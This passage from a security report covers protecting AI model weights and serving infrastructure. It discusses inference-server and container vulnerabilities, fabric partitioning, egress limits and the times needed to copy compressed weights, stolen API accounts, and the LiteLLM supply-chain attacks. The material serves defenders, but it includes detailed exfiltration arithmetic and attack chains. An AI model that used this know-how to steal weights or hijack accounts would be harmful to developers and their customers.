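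Part of the reason is PyTorch, the software library that vLLM uses to coordinate the machines. Its communication features send messages unencrypted, accept connections from anywhere and have no authorisation protocol, which its developers left out for speed. A single-machine deployment can be affected too, because PyTorch may open a port on all of the machine's network interfaces. A port that the developer considers internal might therefore be reachable from outside.

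vLLM's optional API key covers less than its name suggests. It protects only addresses that begin with `/v1`. Other addresses on the same server can run the model or pause it without a key. vLLM therefore recommends placing a proxy in front that admits only a short list of requests. The identity rule for the router does the same job, provided it names the permitted function and doesn't simply allow the router to "connect".

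Advising operators to isolate the network is reasonable for software whose machines have to exchange data this quickly. But the software is unsafe without that isolation, and the operators responsible for setting it up don't always read the security page.

### ShadowMQ and its successors

Several inference servers have had the same flaw in these internal channels, which Oligo Security named ShadowMQ in November 2025 (The Hacker News, 2025). The servers exchanged messages through a library called ZeroMQ and decoded them with pickle, Python's format for storing objects. A pickled message can contain instructions as well as data, and Python runs those instructions while decoding it. A server that accepts pickled messages from any sender therefore lets anyone who can reach it run code on it.

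Oligo first found the problem in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024, then in products from Nvidia, Modular and others. Developers had copied code from one project to the next, sometimes line for line. The vulnerable file in SGLang, another popular inference server, was adapted from vLLM, according to a comment at the top of the file. Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the public internet, but says only that some clearly belonged to production inference servers. Many other programs use ZeroMQ, so the total is weak evidence of how many models were at risk.

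vLLM's response is awkward for a developer of very large models. Oligo counts the flaw as fixed because vLLM made a new, unaffected engine the default. The entry in OSV, a database of flaws in open-source software, shows that the maintainers decided not to repair the old engine. They reasoned that the flaw affected only models split in a particular way across several machines, which they didn't expect to be common. For a 1 TB model, splitting the work across machines is hard to avoid. Two other flaws in vLLM's multi-machine features had similar causes. One left a channel open on all network interfaces, where outsiders could read customers' requests, according to Red Hat's *CVE-2025-30202*. The other let an attacker run code through a cache-transfer service that, as OSV records, the maintainers had meant only for private networks.

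Oligo correctly warned in its report that SGLang's fixes were incomplete. In March 2026 CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, described two more places where SGLang decoded pickle messages without authentication. *CVE-2026-3060* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, gives one of these flaws a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. SGLang fixed both in version 0.5.10.

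CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) describes another vulnerability, from July. It affects only operators who have turned on a backup feature for models whose parts run on different machines. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14890* (2026) scores it 9.1, and Enginsight's *CVE-2026-14890* (2026) lists versions up to 0.5.14 as affected. When CERT/CC published its notice, the maintainers had not responded and no patch existed. They had begun moving to a safer message format, but the setting that allows pickle was still on by default.

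Ordinary segmentation works very well against flaws of this kind, because an attacker has to reach the internal port to exploit them, and the rule table closes that port to everything outside the replica. CERT/CC also recommends this approach. When a flaw has no patch, network restrictions and a change of settings may be the operator's only defenses.

### Triton and the Nvidia Container Toolkit

Segmentation helps less when the attack arrives as a permitted request. *Breaking NVIDIA Triton*, by the cloud security company Wiz, describes a chain of three flaws in Triton, Nvidia's open-source inference server. An error message revealed the name of a private area of memory, and a feature for sharing memory with clients didn't check whether a client was allowed to use the area it named. Someone without an account on the server could potentially have taken it over, stolen the model, read customers'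 data or changed the answers. Wiz reported the flaws on 15 May 2025, and Nvidia published a fix 81 days later.

A strict proxy in front of Triton would probably have made this harder by blocking the memory-sharing feature, which customers of a model service have no reason to use. If an attacker still got through, the rule table would limit which other systems they could reach, but it would not protect the weights, which were already on the compromised server.

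Inference servers run in containers, which add a further risk. The Nvidia Container Toolkit connects containers to the GPUs on their host. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* reports that, in 2025, a privileged helper program in the toolkit accepted settings from the container it was preparing. A malicious container could use this flaw to gain full control of the host and then reach the data and models of other customers on the same hardware. INCIBE lists the flaw's severity score as 9.0. Firewall rules gave no protection because the attack didn't require the host to be reachable from the internet.

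Wiz had already found a similar escape in the toolkit in 2024, and another flaw followed in July 2026. The later flaw let an attacker exploit the gap between when the toolkit checked something and when it used it. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) gives it a score of 8.5, and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* lists code execution and greater privileges among the possible results.

| Product | Flaw | Affected | Fix |
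|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | Versions that decode pickle messages | Safer format, October 2024 |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Old V0 engine across several machines | None for V0; V1 is unaffected |
| Nvidia TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | Versions before the May 2025 fix | Message authentication |
| Modular Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | Versions before the June 2025 fix | Safer format |
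| SGLang | CVE-2026-3059 and CVE-2026-3060 | 0.5.5 to 0.5.9 for the second | 0.5.10 |
| SGLang | CVE-2026-14890 | Up to 0.5.14 | None at publication on 16 July 2026 |
| Nvidia Triton | CVE-2025-23319 and two others | Versions before 25.07 | 25.07 |
| Nvidia Container Toolkit | CVE-2025-23266 | Up to 1.17.7 | 1.17.8 |
| Nvidia Container Toolkit | CVE-2026-24260 | Up to 1.19.0 | 1.19.1 |

The risk of a container escape depends on who can supply containers. If machines run only the developer's own signed software, an attacker must first get a malicious container past the signature check or break into a genuine one. On a service that runs other customers' containers on the same GPUs, any customer can attempt an escape from their own container. Wiz concludes that containers are not a strong security barrier and that services with several tenants should add at least one strong barrier, such as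 a virtual machine. A confidential virtual machine, which the developer may want anyway for its memory encryption, would provide this barrier. Messenger and Kularathna recommend that AI agents that run code they have written do so in a sandbox that separates the container from the host's operating system.

### One replica as one trust zone

The easiest remedy is to accept that the machines in a replica trust each other and to guard the edge of the group. vLLM effectively recommends this. Nothing else should run inside the zone, and only the connections listed in the rule table should cross its edge. The drawback is that an attacker who takes over one machine can probably reach everything in the replica.

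A zone should hold no more than one replica. If the 50 replicas in cloud C, each serving 100 customers, share one open network, a single breach can expose the prompts of 5,000 customers. Separating the replicas cuts this to 100 but does almost nothing to protect the weights, because each replica holds a complete copy. A developer most concerned about theft of the weights should therefore focus on securing the edge of each zone instead.

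Dedicated hosts keep other tenants' containers off the servers that run the replica, but they can waste accelerators. With eight accelerators per server, each replica of ten needs two servers to itself and leaves six accelerators unused. The whole service would take 300 servers, compared with 188 if replicas could share them. The developer can use the spare accelerators to hold more of the key-value cache, so the extra 112 servers are not entirely wasted. As a compromise, the developer's own replicas can share servers with each other but not with any other company's software. This keeps out malicious customers of the cloud, though a compromised host could then expose two replicas instead of one.

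### Partitioned fabrics

A fabric is the network of cards, cables and switches that connects the servers in a cluster. Dividing it into partitions can keep replicas apart without giving up RDMA. Watson and colleagues tested this on Isambard-AI, a British supercomputer with Nvidia chips and HPE's Slingshot network. (Several of them work for HPE.) Slingshot gives each partition a number, and the checks work as follows:

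1. A privileged program on each machine decides which containers may use the network card and which partition they belong to.
2. When a container tries to open an RDMA connection, the system checks that it has this permission.
3. The card marks every outgoing packet with the partition number.
4. The switch forwards the packet only to receivers in the same partition.
5. The receiving card checks the number again before it delivers the data.

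By default, containers on the same machine share access to the card, so the system can't distinguish between them in the second step. The researchers used a design by Friese and colleagues that ties the permission to each container's network namespace, an identifier the container can't change from inside.

The partitions worked in basic tests. Two containers could communicate when they had the same partition number and lost contact when the researchers changed one of the numbers. When a third container presented another container's credentials to listen in, the system refused the request because it came from the wrong namespace. The researchers call this testing preliminary, and it did not cover an attacker who had escaped from a container and controlled the host, where the program in the first step runs.

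Partitioning didn't meaningfully reduce speed. Small messages between machines took about 3.11 microseconds with or without it. That was 0.89 microseconds longer than on the same machines without Kubernetes, and this extra delay didn't grow with message size. Large messages reached the full 200 gigabits per second in every setup.

The researchers also served Llama 3.1 405B with vLLM on eight GPUs in two machines. Their partitioned setup produced about three times as many tokens per second as one that followed the supercomputing centre's standard instructions for vLLM. The researchers say they had optimised their own setup by accident, so the comparison mostly reflects differences other than partitioning and isn't evidence that partitions make inference faster. It does suggest that partitions needn't slow a large model down.

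Most of the drawbacks came from complexity. The team had to modify drivers and libraries and keep several loosely connected programs working together. Each network card could support only three of the isolated services at a time, which limits how many containers can share a machine. Partition numbers ran out if nobody deleted finished jobs. The most serious problem was that containers using the fast network had to run with broad privileges on the host. The researchers admit that this undermines the isolation they wanted, and it would be especially harmful alongside a flaw like those in the Nvidia toolkit.

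*Closing the HPC-Cloud Convergence Gap* (2025) compares this approach with others for InfiniBand. It describes Bedrock, for example, which uses programmable switches to check where RDMA traffic comes from and whether the sender has access. A developer using three clouds may find a different fabric in each and will have to ask each provider how it separates tenants.

### Network cards and encrypted links

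A rule that runs on the host fails if an attacker controls the host. Some network cards, such as AWS's Nitro and Nvidia's BlueField, enforce rules on their own processor, so an attacker who escapes from a container still can't change them. Such a card can keep blocking connections to other replicas after the host's operating system is compromised, which makes it a much better place for the last rule than a proxy on the host.

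The card also takes control away from the developer, because the provider usually manages it on a rented machine. This helps against intruders and other tenants, but not against the provider's own administrators. The card can't control NVLink traffic between GPUs in the same server or rack, because that traffic doesn't pass through it. It also inspects only packets, so it can't distinguish an RDMA read that is part of normal inference from one that is part of a theft.

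Partitions and cards control where data may go, but anyone who taps the cable can still read it unless it is encrypted. The server's processor can encrypt RDMA traffic, but the extra work defeats much of the purpose of RDMA. A network card can encrypt it faster, but *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* describes cards with this feature as expensive and likely to tie the buyer to one vendor. The paper proposes encrypting on programmable switches instead, which spares the servers the work but leaves the data readable on the cable between each server and its switch, where a technician could tap it. A research protocol called sRDMA adds authentication and encryption to RDMA itself, but only for InfiniBand.

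For a leading model, encryption should start at the accelerator, as it does on Nvidia's newer protected GPUs. The data then stays private in transit even if the network card, switch or host can't be trusted. If a cloud doesn't offer this encryption between servers, the developer can try to fit each replica inside one group of encrypted links, even if that means fewer, larger accelerators. If that isn't possible, the developer has to rely on the provider's partitions and on locks around the cables.

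## Limiting how fast data can leave

Under the rule table, an attacker who controls an inference server has to disguise the weights as answers to customers and send them out through the router, or hide them in log entries. Because the weights are far larger than the answers, a developer can limit egress, the data leaving the serving network, to a rate that is high enough for the answers but makes copying the weights take days or months. Such a limit does little to protect small secrets, such as a customer's document or a data key.

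### Copying time

The calculation is a single division:

copying time = size of the weights ÷ permitted rate

At the 10 gigabits per second of the earlier examples, the 1 TB model takes about 13 minutes to leave. At 1 megabyte (MB) per second, it takes a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. The slower rate reduces what a thief can take during the exposure window, though it doesn't shorten the window itself. If the developer notices the theft after a day, the thief has 86 GB, less than a tenth of the model.

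Each added cloud weakens the limit. If A, B and C each allow 1 MB per second, a thief with access to all three can copy a different third of the weights from each and finish in about 3.9 days. Breaking into each cloud separately would be hard, but one flaw in the shared serving software may give access to all three. The developer could instead divide a total of 1 MB per second equally among the clouds. A cloud that suddenly received more customers would need part of the others' shares, so the three limits have to be coordinated.

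### How much honest traffic needs

The limit can't be lower than the traffic customers pay for. With 150 replicas, 100 requests at a time on each and 50 tokens per second per request, the example service produces 750,000 tokens per second, so a million per second is a reasonable allowance for a busy hour. At four bytes of text per token, that is 4 MB per second, enough for 1 TB to leave in 2.9 days. A limit of 1 MB per second in each cloud is too strict for this service unless the developer finds a way to shrink the answers.

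The four bytes per token cover only the text. Services often stream answers one token at a time, and every network message also carries addresses and encryption data. With 100 bytes of overhead per token, the traffic comes to 104 MB per second, and a limit that allows this would let 1 TB out in under three hours. Sending 25 tokens per message cuts the traffic to 8 MB per second, and customers see the answer arrive in two small bursts a second, which seems a very minor drawback.

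Images and audio need far more bandwidth than text. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) assumes that an average user of a text service receives ten pages a day, or about 30 kilobytes. A single 1 MB image would be about 33 times as much. A developer should probably run image and voice models on separate machines with their own limits, so that the most valuable text model can keep a tight limit.

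Limiting each replica separately helps more than anything else. Each of the 150 replicas has a share of about 27 kilobytes per second of the 4 MB per second, and copying 1 TB at that rate takes 434 days. Because traffic is uneven, the developer might allow each replica twice its average, which halves the time to 217 days. A thief who controls all 150 replicas can still copy a different part from each, but has to keep control of all of them until the copying is finished.

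Compressing the answers lowers the minimum further. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), two of whom work at Anthropic, study how much answers can be compressed in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*. A token is one entry in a vocabulary of about 100,000, so a number of about 17 bits can identify it. For the example service, sending these numbers instead of text would cut the minimum from 4 MB per second to about 2.1 and raise the copying time from 2.9 days to 5.4. Common compression software reduces most text to about a third of its size. Methods that use a language model to predict the next word reduce text such as Wikipedia to about a tenth. At that ratio, the example service would need 0.4 MB per second, and copying would take 29 days.

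Rinberg and colleagues also asked the model to rewrite its answer more briefly before compressing it, which reduced the size to about 3% of the original. That would give 96 days, but customers would receive the rewrite instead of the original answer. All the methods that rely on a language model also need one inside the boundary to compress every answer and another outside to restore it, which could be expensive for a service producing a million tokens per second.

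The ten bits in the paper's title refer to a more extreme method, in which a small model outside asks the large one ten yes-or-no questions and then revises its own answer. On a set of school mathematics problems, this corrected 23% of the small model's wrong answers to problems that a larger model had got right. The small model corrected 19% when it answered its own questions, so most of the gain came from reconsidering its answer. The method is still some way from replacing ordinary answers.

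### Compressed weights

Thieves can also compress a model, and they have an advantage over its developer, who needs the compressed version to run quickly straight away. A thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with further training, at a small fraction of the original cost. Brown and colleagues estimate that thieves could shrink weights by 16 to 100 times this way, which would cut the copying time in their scenario from months to days.

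These multiples look too high for the example model because they assume 16-bit weights. The example model uses 8-bit weights, which are already half that size. The best-tested result is for a small model of 1.5 billion parameters, which lost 1.6% of its accuracy on a general knowledge test when compressed to 1.15 bits per parameter. That made it about 14 times smaller, rather than 16. The same compression would make the example model about seven times smaller, leaving 144 GB. The 100-fold figure, which also starts from 16 bits, would leave 20 GB.

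| Permitted rate | Full 1 TB | 144 GB | 20 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 2 minutes | 16 seconds |
| 4 MB per second (the whole service's text) | 2.9 days | 10 hours | 83 minutes |
| 3 MB per second (1 MB in each cloud) | 3.9 days | 13 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 1 MB per second | 11.6 days | 40 hours | 5.6 hours |
| 27 kilobytes per second (one replica) | 434 days | 62 days | 8.7 days |

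The last column is speculative. Brown and colleagues found that larger models seem easier to compress, but they judged this by how closely the compressed weights matched the originals and didn't test whether a large model still worked after repair. A developer still can't assume the column is wrong, so it would be prudent to plan for the 144 GB copy but set a tighter limit than the first calculation suggests, in case a 20 GB copy is feasible.

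The paper also gives a formula for the thief's chance of finishing unnoticed, (1 − *p*)ᵀ, where *p* is the developer's fixed daily chance of noticing the theft and *T* is the number of days copying takes. With a 5% daily chance and a limit of 1 MB per second, the thief succeeds 55% of the time with the full model and 92% with the 144 GB compressed copy. At one replica's rate, even the compressed copy succeeds only about 4% of the time.

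### Partial and slow copies

Brown and colleagues assume that part of a model is worth far less than all of it. This is probably true if a thief has only the first tenth of the layers. It's less clear if the thief has nine-tenths, because their paper also shows how much information a model can lose and still recover with training. A developer that interrupts a theft at 90% should assume that the thief may end up with something usable.

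Assuming a fixed daily chance of detection is also too simple, since a thief can copy more slowly to be less noticeable. Suppose an alarm sounds when the service sends 10% more data than expected. A thief who stays just below that threshold can copy 0.4 MB per second, enough to take the full model in 29 days or the 144 GB version in about four. A 1% threshold would increase these times to 289 and 42 days, but customers' demand varies by more than 1% from day to day, so the alarm would sound constantly.

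A better check compares the data leaving each replica with the tokens billed for that replica's answers. The two should agree closely no matter how busy the service is. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) studies the further step of verifying the answers themselves to detect weights hidden in them. It also recommends that every outgoing message match an incoming request, which forces a thief to keep sending prompts through accounts that the developer can investigate. None of this stops someone from approximating the model by collecting its ordinary answers, a risk that *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also raises.

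If theft is slow, the developer has time to change the weights before the thief finishes copying them. Brown and colleagues consider a moving-target defence that would do this. If the developer could store the weights in a different but equivalent form each week, pieces copied in different weeks wouldn't fit together, so a thief would have to copy everything within one week. Of the defences they tested, Brown and colleagues think a hidden watermark in the weights is the most promising, because it needs few resources and is fairly hard to remove. A watermark would help to prove where a stolen copy came from, but it wouldn't prevent the theft.

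### Anthropic's bandwidth controls

Anthropic is the clearest public example of a developer that uses such limits. In May 2025 it said it had put "preliminary" egress bandwidth controls around the systems that hold its weights. It called this control more experimental than most of its other new ones, which followed established practice. Security systems can block traffic that looks unusual. Anthropic expected to lower the limits until even an attacker who had deeply compromised its systems would find it very difficult to copy the weights unnoticed. It also said it might eventually have to move weights to networks with no outside connection.

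The company reported that setting a limit, regardless of the rate, improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks, because its engineers had to find out which data was leaving its systems and why. Any developer would probably find the same, since an unexplained flow is hard to spot among hundreds that nobody has listed.

Later accounts contain little information on how well the limits work. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report no longer calls them preliminary, and says they make copying "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect. Anthropic repeated that wording in its April report on Mythos Preview. Neither report gives a rate, a copying time or the share of systems covered. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the limits are still on the company's list of ten controls, but the public version omits caveats on six of the ten without saying which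 six.

Anthropic has a fair reason to keep the exact rate secret, because a thief would use it to avoid triggering the alarm. It could still publish a minimum copying time for its largest model, such as "more than 30 days from any one site", without helping a thief much. Until it does, outsiders can't tell whether its limits are closer to the first row of the table or the last.

### Who enforces the limit

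Like the last segmentation rule, the limit belongs on a switch or network card that an attacker on the server can't change. The provider usually manages that equipment. The developer can request a limit through the control plane, but anyone with enough control-plane privileges can raise it. Changes to the limit therefore need the same two-person approval as changes to the key policy.

The limit also has to surround the inference servers themselves and count traffic to other customers of the same cloud as leaving. A limit at the point where cloud C connects to the internet doesn't cover traffic between two of C's customers, so a thief could rent a machine in C, copy the weights to it over the fast internal network, and then send them out slowly from an account that the developer doesn't control. Anthropic has a related control that stops anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside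 its own security perimeter.

In a provider-run service, the developer may not control any of this equipment. Anthropic says customers can use Claude Opus 4.6 through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's services, so those companies would presumably have to set the limits on how fast its weights can leave. Anthropic's 2025 list of required controls for its partners doesn't mention egress limits. The list may be incomplete, but if it isn't, egress limits, the company's most distinctive protection for its weights, may not cover many of the machines that hold them.

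The provider's administrators could also lift a limit on its network, and a technician may be able to take the weights without using the network. Brown and colleagues exclude anyone who can carry the weights out on a USB drive, and a 1 TB drive fits in a pocket. Rate limits mainly defend against remote attackers, so the developer still depends on encryption, guards and searches at the door to protect against physical theft.

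### The route that has to be fast

A developer that serves from several clouds can't make every path slow, because it has to deliver the weights to each cloud. In the example, the publishing program copies each new model from A to B and C. At 1 MB per second, each copy would take 11.6 days, which is too long for a planned release, let alone an urgent fix. The developer therefore needs an approved bulk route that runs at about 10 gigabits per second. A thief who gains control of this route can move data at the same speed.

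The developer can at least keep the route closed most of the time. With 12 releases a year and two copies per release, it needs to be open for 24 periods of about 13 minutes, or five hours and 20 minutes a year. Any traffic outside those periods is suspicious. During a release, the route should carry exactly 2 TB to two known addresses, and the transfer should stop automatically if it exceeds that amount or goes to any other address. These rules are much easier to check than the content of customers' answers.

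Each cloud also has a second fast path that must stay open, from the weight store to the replicas. If the 50 replicas in C each restart once a day and load 1 TB, C's weight store sends out 50 TB daily, an average of about 580 MB per second. A limit at that rate would let a thief take the model in half an hour, so the store needs strict rules about who may read from it instead of a rate limit. Anthropic describes a useful rule that rejects operations on sensitive resources when the request comes from outside approved network locations, even if the credentials are valid.

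Both fast paths should carry only encrypted files, so that a thief who copies them still needs the data key. But that key is only 32 bytes long, so a thief could get it out of an inference server hidden in a single answer. If the thief also downloads the encrypted files from a badly guarded store, they have stolen the model without exceeding the limit on answers. Egress limits on the inference servers therefore protect the weights only if outsiders can't use the fast paths or the key can't leave protected memory.

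### The draft SL5 standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) avoids the fast network route altogether. This draft, version 0.1, sets requirements for RAND's highest security level and concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants AI developers to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029.

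Under the draft, every system that touches the weights of a protected model sits in a Weight Enclave, an isolated network inside a single building. Hardware at the boundary limits the rate of outgoing data, so the limit holds even if nobody detects an attack. A developer may have enclaves in several buildings but may not connect them directly by network. Data too large for the limit must travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues give no figure for the limit, which each organisation should calculate from the size of its model and the attackers it expects.

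Physical media would be a practical way to deliver releases. If a courier takes a day to deliver an encrypted 1 TB drive, the weights travel at an average of 11.6 MB per second, over ten times faster than the 1 MB per second line, without opening a network route that a thief could misuse. Monthly releases to three sites would be manageable, but if the 50 replicas in cloud C were spread over five buildings, each building would be a separate enclave and need its own delivery. Training one model across several sites would be much harder because the sites have to exchange large amounts of data continually. The draft lists this as an open question.

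The draft as a whole doesn't suit a public service. The larger network around the enclaves has no external connections either, so customers couldn't send prompts to a model inside it. The draft is mainly intended for a developer whose models do AI research internally, at a stage when the authors expect this work to be worth more than selling access. A developer that serves customers from three rented clouds could follow the draft for its most capable internal model, but not for the models it sells access to.

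Some of the draft's ideas still apply. It suggests processing results inside the enclave to reduce how much data has to leave, for example by removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers. If four-fifths of the example service's tokens were reasoning that customers don't need, removing them would cut traffic from 4 MB per second to 0.8 and raise the time needed to copy the weights from 2.9 days to 14.5. The draft also states its assumption that the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. Every egress limit depends on this assumption, so a small model that produces a lot of video would need other protection.

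The NIST control behind this part of the draft calls for regular exfiltration tests, which a developer can run in ordinary clouds today. The developer can put 1 TB of random data on a test server in each cloud and have its staff try to get the data out through answers, cloud storage and a machine rented under another account. With a limit of 27 kilobytes per second, no more than about 96 MB should leave in an hour.

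## Customer access: accounts, gateways and shared services

An egress limit has to let answers through to every paying customer, so anyone with a customer's credentials can use the model as freely as that customer can. When several companies sell access to one model, the developer doesn't know who all the customers are.

### Direct and resold access

A customer that buys from the developer opens an account, gives a payment method and receives an API key, which identifies the account to the developer's gateway on every request. The developer can see the caller's network address, payment details and prompts, and can log as much of this as its privacy promises allow.

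If a cloud provider resells the model through a service it runs itself, the customer's program presents a credential from the customer's cloud account. It can be temporary, like the credentials the developer's own programs use. The provider checks the account's permissions and adds the charge for tokens to the customer's cloud bill. The developer may learn little beyond the number of tokens sold.

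Independent resellers add another step. OpenRouter, for example, offers many companies' models through one interface. As Fahey (2026) explains in *CacheProbe*, customers sign in to OpenRouter, which then calls the company running the model with OpenRouter's own credentials. That company sees all of OpenRouter's customers as a single customer. The table shows what each party usually knows and controls, though contracts can change this.

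| | Developer sells directly | Cloud provider resells | Independent reseller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who authenticates the customer | Developer | Cloud provider | Reseller |
| Who knows how the customer pays | Developer | Cloud provider | Reseller |
| Who can read and log prompts | Developer, and the host unless hardware prevents it | Cloud provider; the developer only if the provider passes them on | Reseller, and whoever runs the model |
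| Who can block one customer | Developer | Cloud provider | Reseller; others can block only the reseller's whole account |

Some customers will prefer a cloud provider's service because the developer can't read their prompts there. This also means the developer can't search those prompts for misuse and has to rely on the provider to do it.

### How a banned customer returns

A direct customer banned by the developer for trying to write malware could open an account in cloud B. Cloud B has no record of the ban, so the customer appears to be a new company with a valid payment card. If B runs the model service, the developer may never see the prompts that would expose the customer.

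Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes commercial proxy services that resell Claude on a large scale to customers in places where Anthropic doesn't offer it, such as China. These services spread their fraudulent accounts across Anthropic's API and other companies' clouds. When Anthropic bans one account, the service replaces it with another. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

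Suppose, for illustration, that clouds A, B and C each recognise a banned customer 90% of the time. A customer who tries once in each cloud has a 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, chance of getting in somewhere. Ten attempts in each cloud raise that to 96%. Ten attempts in a single cloud give 65%, so the ease of opening new accounts is a bigger problem than the number of clouds.

Sellers can share what they know about banned customers, and Anthropic says it sends technical indicators to other AI labs, cloud providers and authorities. Names are of little use when people invent them, so sellers have to compare payment cards, network addresses and patterns of use. Some honest customers will lose access because they share an address with a banned one. The comparison also requires cloud providers to give customer data to a company they compete with.

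For a model that could help someone build a weapon, the developer should require the same proof of identity in every cloud, even though some customers will find that too much trouble and buy elsewhere. For an ordinary model, sharing indicators is probably enough.

### Stolen accounts

An attacker can avoid identity checks by stealing an account from someone who has passed them. Security researchers call the theft of model access LLMjacking. The security company Sysdig described an early case in 2024, according to TechRadar's *LLM services are being hit by hackers*. Attackers entered a network through a known software flaw, took its AWS credentials and used them to reach Claude. Sysdig estimated that such theft could cost a victim up to $46,000 a day.

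The bills have grown since then. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) summarises an investigation in which Google and its subsidiary Mandiant found charges of more than $100,000 in a day and total bills of up to $1 million. In the most detailed case, a thief made over 500,000 calls in less than eight hours that cost nearly $1 million, or about $2 per call. These are among the worst cases, so they don't show what a typical theft costs.

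TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* claims that costs can reach six figures in six minutes, but the passages it quotes from Google don't include that time. At the rate of the $1 million case, a bill would take about 48 minutes to reach $100,000.

Most thieves start with a stolen cloud credential or an API key left in public code. Clubic's *Abonnements IA à prix cassés pour les clients* explains that they test it with a request limited to a one-token reply, which is too small to trigger a spending alert. They may then create more keys and switch on AI services that the victim never used. One thief kept creating and deleting short-lived service accounts to get around per-account limits. ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度* reports that another asked the victim's cloud provider for a larger GPU allowance and ran large machines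 at the victim's expense.

Much of this access ends up with resellers. Jet Night, an underground service, charges about $60 a month for unlimited use of leading models, and Google thinks the service can make a profit at that price only by using stolen keys. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report, describes discounts of up to 97% and sellers who replace blocked accounts for free. ITmedia reports that the average price of stolen AI accounts more than doubled in 2026, which suggests that blocking accounts has not yet deterred many buyers.

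Criminals also look for model servers that require no credentials. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports 35,000 attack sessions against decoy servers between December 2025 and January 2026, as part of a campaign that resold access to more than 30 providers' models. Because this figure counts attacks on decoys, it is better evidence of how hard criminals are looking than of how much they stole.

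A spending cap is the most direct remedy. In the $1 million case, the thief spent about $2,100 a minute, so a cap of $5,000 a day would have stopped the calls in under two and a half minutes. With an alert based on billing data that arrives an hour late, the thief would have spent about $125,000 before anyone was warned. The cap has to cover the customer's whole account, because a thief can create new service accounts faster than anyone can set limits on them. But a cap also cuts off a customer whose product has suddenly become popular.

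Customers can also turn off models they don't use and require a second person to approve a larger allowance, though this adds some delay. Short-lived credentials are less useful to a thief, but they take more work to set up than an API key and don't help if the thief controls the program that obtains them. Catching the one-token test requires watching for a key's first use from an unfamiliar place, however small the request.

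Stolen accounts are also a problem for the developer, because the thief's prompts appear to come from a reputable company. If the developer applies looser filters to trusted customers, anyone who steals those customers' keys gets the looser filters too.

### LiteLLM and the keys behind a gateway

Many companies buy from several model providers and run their own gateway in front of them. Their programs then need only one interface, and the company can set budgets and keep logs in one place. But the gateway has to hold a credential for every provider, so an attacker who breaks into it can call models in every cloud it connects to without attacking the clouds themselves.

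LiteLLM is widely used open-source software for this job, and attackers compromised it twice in 2026. On 24 March they uploaded two malicious versions to PyPI, the main public collection of Python software. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the versions were available for about 40 minutes. The malicious code searched each machine it ran on for cloud credentials, passwords and other secrets and sent them to the attackers. LiteLLM believes the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used on its own software.

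Trivy's maker, Aqua, had a break-in earlier that month and replaced its credentials, but not all at once. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026) quotes Aqua's explanation that the attacker could have used a still-valid credential to steal the new ones. A company that replaces stolen credentials one by one over several days may therefore expose the new ones to the same attacker.

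The attack did a lot of damage in forty minutes. The security firm Hudson Rock linked an archive of the stolen data to 2,488 corporate domains, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). The OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reports 434,000 affected software pipelines, but this figure comes from an AI-generated summary. Neither figure measures how many thefts led to misuse.

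After March, LiteLLM tightened its release process so that only an account tied to one laptop in its office could publish releases, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*. In October the team relaxed this rule to let two engineers release fixes every day, and attackers struck that same week.

The October attack started with a mistake in May. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* draws on LiteLLM's own analysis for the sequence:

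1. On 27 May someone put a file containing the master key to an experimental LiteLLM system in a public code repository. The team noticed and marked the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it.
2. On 10 October, 136 days later, an attacker used the key to enter that system and take a token belonging to an owner of LiteLLM's code repositories.
3. With the owner's access, the attacker obtained similar tokens from two engineers.
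4. On 21 October the attacker used one stolen token to start a release and another to approve it.
5. LiteLLM's own system then built, signed and published the malicious version.

Early news reports give a different account of how the attacker got in, because LiteLLM published its first theories while still investigating. LiteLLM (2026) now warns that some of those theories were wrong.

The malicious version was downloaded about 49,000 times in under two hours. Many downloads of such software are automated, so this figure isn't a count of victims. The malware ran whenever Python started, even in programs that didn't use LiteLLM, and searched the gateway's database for stored provider credentials. About four and a half hours after the first data theft, the attacker was testing stolen AWS credentials to see which Amazon Bedrock models they gave access to.

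Two-person approval failed here because one attacker held two people's tokens. Requiring each approver to touch a physical security key would have been much harder to defeat remotely, but it would have slowed down a team that wanted to publish every day. The signature didn't protect users either, because the genuine release system had signed the malware. LiteLLM has since stopped using a stored signing key, which prevents theft of that key but wouldn't by itself have stopped this release.

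Customers who had pinned an exact, older version of LiteLLM were safe both times, but they have to install every update deliberately, so security fixes reach them later. The official container image was also safe in March, but in October the attackers replaced several of its tags too, including `latest` and `main-stable`. Pinning an image by its hash is therefore safer than pinning it by its tag.

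A company can also run separate gateways for separate providers, which limits the loss from one break-in but gives up most of the convenience. The company should at least keep credentials out of the gateway's logs. Until March 2026, a bug in LiteLLM could copy customers' keys into its logs in plain text.

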